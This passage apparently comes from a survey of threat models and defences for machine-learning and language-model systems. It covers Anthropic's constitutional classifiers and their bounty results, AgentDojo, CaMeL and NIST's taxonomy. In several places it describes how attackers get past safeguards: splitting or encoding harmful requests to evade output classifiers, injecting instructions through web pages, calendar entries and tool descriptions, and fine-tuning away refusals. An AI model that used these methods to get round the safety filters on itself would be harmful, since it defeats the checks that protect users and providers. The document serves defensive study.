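Without a limit, it is harder to decide what counts as a success. For example, someone can ask a model to repeat a harmful passage already in the request, which produces harmful output but teaches the attacker nothing. Researchers usually use another language model as the judge, and it may count any answer other than a refusal as a success. If a defence filters outputs with a model similar to the judge, both will miss the same harmful answers, and the defence will get a nearly perfect score.

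The theory behind earlier defences is also hard to apply to these systems. Randomised smoothing, for example, guarantees that a label can't change within a certain distance of the input, and nobody has a useful equivalent for all possible prompts. Attack algorithms have to search over discrete words with a vague objective, and Rando and colleagues report that people still found worse cases than automated methods did. Closed models also change without notice, which makes results difficult to repeat.

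They discuss several objections to their own view. One is that ε was always a simplification, and that the field has moved from a toy problem to the real one. Another is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial examples, because a model only has to avoid certain outputs in every context. They reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless questions. A third objection is that newer models are harder to attack. They answer that typical attacks may fail more often while the worst ones still succeed.

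Later work supports some of these arguments more than others. The random version of GCG matched the gradient version, which fits the claim by Rando and colleagues that gradients help little with text. But AI agents have since designed much stronger automated attacks, as described earlier, so people may not keep their lead in finding the worst cases. AgentDojo shows that success can be defined precisely when the attacker wants a particular action, a point that Rando and colleagues concede for prompt injection. Researchers can also limit the attacker by number of attempts or hours instead of by distance, though the result then depends on who is attacking.

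### One request through a chatbot

Suppose a user sends a chatbot a jailbreak that asks for help with a chemical weapon. A provider can intervene at five points:

1. An input classifier reads the prompt and blocks it if it looks harmful. A prompt that hides the request in harmless-looking pieces may get through.
2. The model itself may refuse, because its developer trained it to decline such requests.
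3. If the model starts to answer, a probe can read its activations at each token. This costs almost nothing, since the model has to compute these values anyway.
4. An output classifier reads the answer as it grows and can stop it partway through.
5. Afterwards, the provider can review flagged conversations and restrict or close the account.

The first and fourth points are detection, and the second is robust training. The probe can count as detection or robust inference, depending on the survey. Closing an account belongs to none of the four stages, because it reduces the number of attempts the attacker can make without changing the input, the model or the answer.

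Speed and cost limit what providers can check before the user sees an answer. *Exstill* (2026), which reviews how large providers screen their traffic, describes a slow reasoning model that OpenAI uses for safety decisions. Smaller classifiers select the conversations it assesses, and it sometimes runs in the background while the chatbot continues responding. A check that finishes after the user has received an answer can't block it, but could still lead to action on the user's account.

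### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for its classifiers, which guard against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. A language model used this list to write examples of both, which were then used to train an input classifier and an output classifier. When the rules change, developers can generate new examples and retrain.

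In an automated test with 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks, the classifiers reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also refused an extra 0.38% of real traffic on Claude's website and app and increased computing costs by 23.7%.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all questions in a dangerous field. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody found one that worked on all ten target questions. But the prototype refused far more harmless requests than the later system with the low refusal rate. One report looked like a universal jailbreak but turned out to exploit a programming error, which let up to 128 tokens through after the output classifier had flagged the answer. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that participants in a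 bug bounty did find one universal jailbreak.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to get past the first system. An attacker could scatter a request through a longer text for the model to reassemble, or have the model answer in a code that the output classifier could not interpret without seeing the prompt. Such attacks also make the model less useful to the attacker. On a test of graduate-level science questions, two of them lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%.

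The remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. It cost 50% more than the old pair of classifiers, so Cunningham and colleagues put a cheaper classifier in front of it. In their final system, the first check is a probe that monitors every conversation and passes about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores, which are logits:

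final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

The table compares four versions of the safeguards. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the target questions. Most of these tests had eight such questions.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the old system | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
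| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

If the old system added 23.7% to computation, the new one adds about 0.8%, close to Anthropic's estimate of roughly 1%. The new system's refusal rate of 0.05% was measured over a month of real traffic while it ran in the background. The rate published in 2025 was much higher, at 0.38%, but the old design refused only 0.073% when rebuilt for this comparison, so the new architecture accounts for little of the improvement.

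The evidence on security is thinner. Attackers found one serious vulnerability in the fourth system in 198,000 attempts. At the third system's rate, they would have found about 1.7, so this result doesn't show that the fourth system is stronger. No attack on the fourth system got detailed enough answers to all eight questions, despite an estimated 1,736 hours of work. The same was true of the third system in the bounty programme, but experts outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks with considerable effort and automated tools.

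### When two layers miss the same attack

Suppose two filters each miss 10% of attacks, and either one can block a request. If their errors are independent, the share of attacks that gets past both is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. If both filters miss exactly the same attacks, it is 10%, and the second filter adds nothing. Between these two cases,

share missed by both = 0.01 + 0.09ρ

where ρ is the correlation between the two filters' errors. With a correlation of 0.5, the pair misses 5.5%. The errors on harmless requests accumulate as well. If each filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of them, the pair blocks up to 0.2%.

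Two filters are more likely to make different errors if they use different evidence. Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe, which reads the guarded model's activations, with two separate language models that classify the text. On about 7,000 conversations from human attackers, the larger text classifier's scores correlated less with the probe's than with the smaller text classifier's. Combining the probe with the larger classifier also gave the lowest attack success rate, even though all three were trained on much the same data. The researchers tuned the weight of each score on the test set, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did almost as well.

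Classifying defences by stage does not show this correlation. An input classifier and an output classifier act at different times, but they may share training data and blind spots. The probe and the classifier in Anthropic's final system both act while the model generates its output, but they complement each other well.

The 1% in the example is also an average over a fixed collection of attacks. An attacker who finds one method that beats both filters can use it repeatedly, and an adaptive attacker will look for such a method. If the service reveals which layer blocked a request, the attacker can work on the layers one at a time. It is encouraging if the filters make independent errors on old attacks, but that doesn't guarantee a 1% failure rate against new ones.

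### Defence by system design

Filters and training are meant to prevent attacks from fooling the model. Another approach is to assume that some attacks will succeed and limit what the model can do when that happens. Security engineers call this privilege separation, which means giving each part of a system only the permissions it needs.

AgentDojo includes a simple version called a tool filter. Before the agent reads any outside content, it chooses the tools it needs for the user's task, and the software removes the rest. If the task is to count today's appointments, the agent keeps access to the calendar but can't send email. A malicious calendar entry may still lead the model to try to send the attacker a security code, but the model has no tool for sending it.

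This filter reduced the attack success rate against GPT-4o to 7.5%. A separate detector reached about 8%, but its false alarms made the agent much less useful. Even with a better prompt, the filter cannot stop attacks that need only the tools required for the user's task. For example, an agent paying a bill needs a tool for sending money, and it could use the same tool to pay the attacker. In 17% of AgentDojo's test cases, the tools needed for the user's task were enough for the attack. The 7.5% rate was measured with a fixed attack message, so an attacker who concentrated on such cases might succeed more often.

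The filter can also make an agent less useful, because some tasks don't allow the agent to choose its tools in advance. An agent asked to deal with whatever is in the inbox can't know which tools it needs until it has read the messages. It must either keep every tool, which removes the protection, or keep only a few and risk being unable to finish. Debenedetti and colleagues also warn that in long sessions an attacker could inject an instruction to wait until a later task provides the right tool. The filter must also treat tool descriptions as untrusted, since an attacker may have written them. In tests by Sakib and colleagues, a filter that took descriptions into account suppressed attacks through both tool descriptions and tool outputs. Repeating the user's request or marking untrusted text helped much less against attacks in descriptions than against those in outputs.

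More elaborate designs separate planning from reading. In CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025), one model receives only the user's request and turns it into a program of tool calls. A second model reads the untrusted content but has no tools and can only return data to the program. The software running the program records where each piece of data came from and checks the data against a policy before each call.

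In another AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to invite Dora to Slack using the email address on her website. The program opens the page, extracts the address and sends the invitation. Hidden instructions on the page can't add a step, because the planning model never receives them. An attacker who can edit the page could still replace Dora's address with another. The policy could block invitations to addresses taken from web pages, or require the user's approval first, but either would make the agent less convenient.

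No design of this kind protects the content itself. If a user asks for a hotel recommendation, text in a hotel's listing could make the model that reads it favour that hotel, without the agent exceeding its permissions. Permissions also do little against jailbreaks, where the harm is in the answer.

A test of another architecture shows how strict checking can make an agent less useful. *Parallax* (2026) checks the actions that an agent proposes before they run. In its default configuration, it blocked none of 50 legitimate actions, such as writing files and sending email, though with so small a sample the true rate of wrongly blocked actions could be as high as about 6%. At maximum security, it blocked 18 of the 50, or 36%. A classifier trained on the text of prompt injections caused 14 of these errors by mistaking ordinary agent actions for attacks.

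System design fits none of the four defence stages, because it need not flag or clean the input, change the weights or alter how the model computes its answer. Its protection also depends little on whether the attacker has white-box, gray-box or black-box access. An attacker with the model's weights may manipulate the model's output every time and still be unable to use a tool that the software has removed. Someone who runs an open-weight model can switch off all these controls, but in an indirect prompt injection the victim is the person running the agent, who has good reason to keep them on.

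## Other ways to describe attackers and defences

Researchers and standards bodies have proposed several schemes that replace or extend the white-box, gray-box and black-box categories. Suya and colleagues divide black-box attacks by the queries, feedback and data available to the attacker, but their scheme covers only attacks on classifiers. Other schemes cover more kinds of system, though most still include the three categories in some form.

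### The NIST taxonomy

NIST's taxonomy, AI 100-2 E2025, separates predictive AI, such as classifiers, from generative AI. It classifies attacks on predictive AI by stage (training or deployment) and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

An attacker can have three goals. An availability breakdown stops other people from using the system, an integrity violation makes it produce outputs that suit the attacker, and a privacy compromise leaks information about the training data or the model. The next table lists the attacker's capabilities, including those listed separately for generative AI.

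| Capability | What it means | Predictive AI | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data control | The attacker adds or alters some training examples | Yes | Yes |
| Model control | The attacker changes the model's parameters | Yes | Yes |
| Query access | The attacker sends inputs and sees outputs | Yes | Yes |
| Testing data control | The attacker alters inputs to the deployed model | Yes | No |
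| Source code control | The attacker alters the code of the learning algorithm | Yes | No |
| Label limit | The attacker can't choose the labels of training examples | Yes | No |
| Resource control | The attacker alters documents or web pages that the model reads | No | Yes |

Label limit is an odd entry because it is a restriction, not a capability. The list is otherwise useful because NIST links each class of attack to the capabilities it needs. A backdoor attack, for example, usually requires control of both training and test data, because the attacker has to plant the trigger and later use it in a test input. The labels "white-box" and "black-box" don't indicate whether an attacker has this control.

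NIST keeps white-box, gray-box and black-box as levels of attacker knowledge. Its white-box attacker has "full knowledge about the ML system", including the training data, and its black-box attacker has "minimal, and sometimes no knowledge at all". Gray-box covers the range between them, such as an attacker who has the parameters but not the training data. Taken literally, these definitions make most published white-box attacks gray-box, because attacks such as PGD need the weights but not the training data. In its section on white-box evasion, however, NIST requires the attacker to know only the architecture and parameters.

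NIST's definition of white-box knowledge also includes knowledge of the defence, so an attacker who has the weights but doesn't know about a separate purifier would be gray-box.

#### Generative AI

For generative AI, NIST adds a fourth goal, misuse enablement, which means getting around the restrictions that a system's owner has placed on its use. It then organises attacks mainly by how the attacker reaches the model:

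- Supply chain attacks tamper with the training data or with a model that others will build on.
- In direct prompting attacks, which include jailbreaks, the attacker is the system's main user.
- Indirect prompt injection relies on resource control.

The taxonomy covers attacker knowledge in one paragraph, which refers back to the definitions for predictive AI. It counts both gradient-based searches and handwritten jailbreaks as direct prompting attacks, although only gradient-based searches need a model's weights. This arrangement suits language models better than the white-box, gray-box and black-box categories do, because it separates a chatbot's user from someone who writes a web page that the chatbot reads.

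NIST's taxonomy still omits some important differences. It lists both fine-tuning APIs and openly available weights as examples of model control, but a fine-tuning customer can't read the weights or switch off the provider's filters. NIST notes that query access varies with the settings a user can change and the detail of the outputs, but doesn't categorise these variations. The taxonomy doesn't record the number of queries or the size of a change either, so two attacks in the same class may not be comparable. It also excludes ordinary cyberattacks on the platform that runs the model.

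### Describing the whole system

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that threat models should describe the whole system, because attackers rarely face a model on its own. Their team included people from Meta and Norton, and one of their case studies is Facebook's spam defence, which has four layers:

1. The automation layer looks for bots and scripts, and blocks attackers who query the system repeatedly in a short time.
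2. The access layer looks for fake or stolen accounts.
3. The activity layer looks for behaviour that differs from that of normal users.
4. The application layer classifies the content itself, for example as nudity or hate speech.

Most research papers study only a classifier like those in the fourth layer. A spammer has to get past all four layers and usually can't tell which one blocked an attempt. The same input can bring different responses, such as a ban, a CAPTCHA or no immediate action. Apruzzese and colleagues call a system invisible if ordinary users can't readily see it working. Most query attacks assume a black-box attacker who gets a clear answer to every query, which an invisible system doesn't provide.

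#### Evidence on real attackers

In a second case study, Apruzzese and colleagues looked for adversarial examples among phishing pages. In July 2022, a commercial detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and marked 9,174 as uncertain. The researchers reviewed 4,600 of these by eye, until they had found 100 that might be adversarial. The attackers had used simple tricks, such as blurring a logo (23 pages), cropping it (20) or leaving out the company's name (16), and nothing suggested that they had computed gradients.

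NIST also reports that in the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks using masks, deepfakes or pictures of someone else.

The phishing evidence supports a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they can't be certain how attackers made any given page. Their sample also contains only pages that the detector classified with low confidence, so it excludes fully successful adversarial examples, which the detector would have classified as harmless with high confidence.

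The third case study shows why the number of queries is a poor measure of an attacker's effort. In a 2021 contest, teams had to alter ten phishing pages to evade seven detectors. Four teams succeeded with every page against every detector. The winning team of two people used 320 queries and finished on the last of the contest's 42 days. The third-placed team was one person, who used 608 queries but finished on day 12. These dates exaggerate the difference in effort, because the winners had partly been waiting to see how others did.

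#### The proposal and its cost

Apruzzese and colleagues ask researchers to replace the box labels with a threat model that states the attacker's goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy for every component of the system. They class knowledge of each component as perfect, limited or zero, and specify access as, for example, read or write. An attacker who knows everything about a model but nothing about its preprocessing therefore has limited knowledge of the system.

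The threat model should also estimate the resources that attackers and defenders need, including human time. Only three of the 88 papers the team reviewed gave a cost in dollars, and none measured human effort, according to slides from a 2023 talk on the paper.

This description captures the advantages of an attacker who never touches the model, but completing it requires a lot of information. Outsiders seldom know the components of a commercial system, so Apruzzese and colleagues also ask companies to publish outlines of their designs and to work with researchers. Only 20% of the papers they reviewed included experiments on real systems.

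Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 practitioners and reached a milder conclusion. The threat models behind all six types of attack they studied do occur in practice, but research often assumes that attackers can make too many queries or access too much of the training data. They recruited participants partly through personal contacts and social media. They also excluded people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so the results provide little evidence about applications built on chatbots.

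#### Does it matter that attackers don't compute gradients?

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the same argument to network intrusion detection, where outsiders have no access to the gradients and no interface for queries. But its evidence about real attackers comes from earlier work by Apruzzese and others.

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) replies that an attacker could use much the same strategy as a gradient-based search but pick changes at random. The AgentDojo tests described earlier support this, since GCG did at least as well there with random substitutions. A gradient-based test can therefore reveal weaknesses that attackers could find by other means.

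The cost of an attack has also changed since 2022. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, then head of AI at the security company Sophos, as saying that the expensive part was the engineering, not the optimisation. AI agents can now do much of that engineering, so how attackers behaved in 2022 is weak evidence of how they behave today.

### No change, input change and model change

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *New Emerged Security and Privacy of Pre-trained Model*, sort attacks by what the attacker alters:

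- **No-change attacks** leave the model as it is and extract information from it, for example to copy it or find out whether it was trained on a particular item.
- **Input-change attacks** alter what the model reads, as adversarial examples and jailbreaks do.
- **Model-change attacks** alter the weights or architecture.

They sort defences in the same way. By their definitions, a separate detector is a no-change defence, a purifier is an input-change defence and robust training is a model-change defence. Robust inference doesn't fit a single category, because a probe changes nothing, while randomised smoothing adds noise to the input.

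The scheme is almost as short as the white-box, gray-box and black-box classification, and it distinguishes reading a model's weights from changing them. It also shows who can use a defence.

The problems come from the threat model that Yang and colleagues attach to each category. They say attackers who change the input know nothing about the model, but they include gradient-based attacks, which they say require white-box access. They also say attackers who change the model have white-box access and can't attack closed models, but the fine-tuning attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 described earlier are counterexamples.

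### Attack catalogues and risk scores

MITRE ATLAS is a public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems, run by the US non-profit MITRE. Like ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of conventional cyberattacks, it describes attacks by their tactics (what the attacker wants to achieve at each step) and techniques (how they do it).

One case in ATLAS, as summarised by NIST, is an attack on Proofpoint's email protection. Researchers trained a copy of the model and used what they learned from it to evade the real system. The attack starts with black-box access to the product and continues with white-box access to the copy, so listing its steps describes it better than a single label. Other cases cover detectors from Palo Alto Networks and Cylance. NIST stresses that these were demonstrations by researchers, not attacks in the wild, so they can show a company which attacks are possible but not how likely they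 are.

Risk methods try to estimate that likelihood. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021) combines ordinary cyberattacks and attacks on machine learning in one graph. Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, automate most of the work, in five steps:

1. The system's owner fills in a questionnaire about the system, its security and the harm an attack would do. The answers concern one type of attacker, such as an employee or a customer, and those on security and harm are on a scale from 0 to 1.
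2. A ready-made table links each attack to the conditions it needs and the harm it causes.
3. The software looks up success rates for similar attacks in a dataset compiled from research papers.
4. It computes a risk score for each attack.
5. It ranks the attacks by score.

A language model rewrites the questionnaire to suit the system, so the owner needs to know the system but not adversarial machine learning. Shapira and colleagues tried FRAME on six applications, including an email security system, and report that its results agreed closely with experts' analysis.

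Unlike a taxonomy or a catalogue, FRAME shows an owner which attack to deal with first. But its scores depend on the owner's guesses and on published success rates, which are often not comparable. The owner must also complete the questionnaire again for each type of attacker.

Even a good estimate may not lead to a stronger model. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) cites a sample of 28 companies, only six of which were ready to assign staff to building robust models. It argues that robust training often costs a business more than the attacks are likely to.

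### The case for the three boxes

The labels white-box, gray-box and black-box are short enough to fit in a table column, and nearly everyone in the field roughly understands them. Most alternative schemes still use them, including NIST's taxonomy, Yang and colleagues' scheme and FRAME's list of attacks.

The short labels are also adequate for the problem they usually describe, a fixed classifier with a stated ε. For example, "white-box, untargeted, CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel value" gives the attacker's knowledge, goal and permitted changes. If the defence is adversarial training, an attacker who has the weights also has the defence. The attacker can change only the image, and can query a private copy of the model without limit. A longer description would add little except the strength of the attack algorithm, which none of these schemes measures well.

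The label is enough here because the rest of the threat model is fixed. When a system has several channels, a separate defence or weights that a customer can change, researchers have to state these too.

### Three attackers described twice

The next table classifies three hypothetical attackers under three of the schemes. The first downloads an adversarially trained image classifier and computes its gradients. The second pays to fine-tune a closed language model, and the third writes a web page that someone else's AI agent will read.

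| Scheme | Image attacker | Fine-tuning customer | Web page author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three boxes | White-box | Black-box, though some surveys say white-box | Black-box |
| Yang and colleagues | Input-change | Model-change, though the definition requires white-box access | Input-change, though the definition assumes the attacker is a user |
| NIST | Integrity violation through testing data control | Misuse enablement through model control | Privacy compromise through resource control |

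NIST's scheme is the only one of the three that separates all the attackers without contradicting its own definitions. A fuller description needs more fields, as in this table:

| | Image attacker | Fine-tuning customer | Web page author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Any wrong label | Answers that the original model would refuse to give | The agent sends its user's private data to the attacker |
| Assets known | Architecture and weights | Their own training examples and the reported training loss | Nothing about the model or the user's task |
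| Channels controlled | The image | The training examples, and prompts to their own copy | The text of one page |
| Changes allowed | At most 8/255 per pixel value | Any examples that pass the provider's screening, and any prompt | Any text on the page |
| Query budget | Unlimited on a private copy | As many as they can pay for before the provider closes the account | One attempt per visit, often with no feedback |
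| Knowledge of the defence | Complete, because it is in the weights | Knows that screening exists, but not its rules | None |

The black-box label hides most of the differences between the customer and the page author. The customer can change the weights, see the results and try again, while the page author can do none of these and may never learn whether the agent read the page. Limiting queries might slow the customer but would do little against the page author, who sends none. Restricting the agent's tools would help against the page author, but not against a customer who only wants a harmful answer.

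Classifying attackers by box also makes the image attacker seem the strongest of the three because they know the most, even though they can't alter the target's weights and may change each pixel value by only about 3%. The other two can write whatever they like in the channels they control.

The longer description takes a paragraph instead of a word, and parts of it may be guesses, since a defender rarely knows how much a page's author has found out. It also provides no ranking of the attackers.

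Changing one field at a time shows that the label is a poor guide to the danger. If the page author could also write the description of one of the agent's tools, the label would still be black-box, but tests by Sakib and colleagues showed that the same text can be far more successful in a tool description against some models. If the page author instead obtained the weights of the agent's model, the label would change to white-box, but gradients gave the attacker little or no help in tests by Hofer and colleagues.
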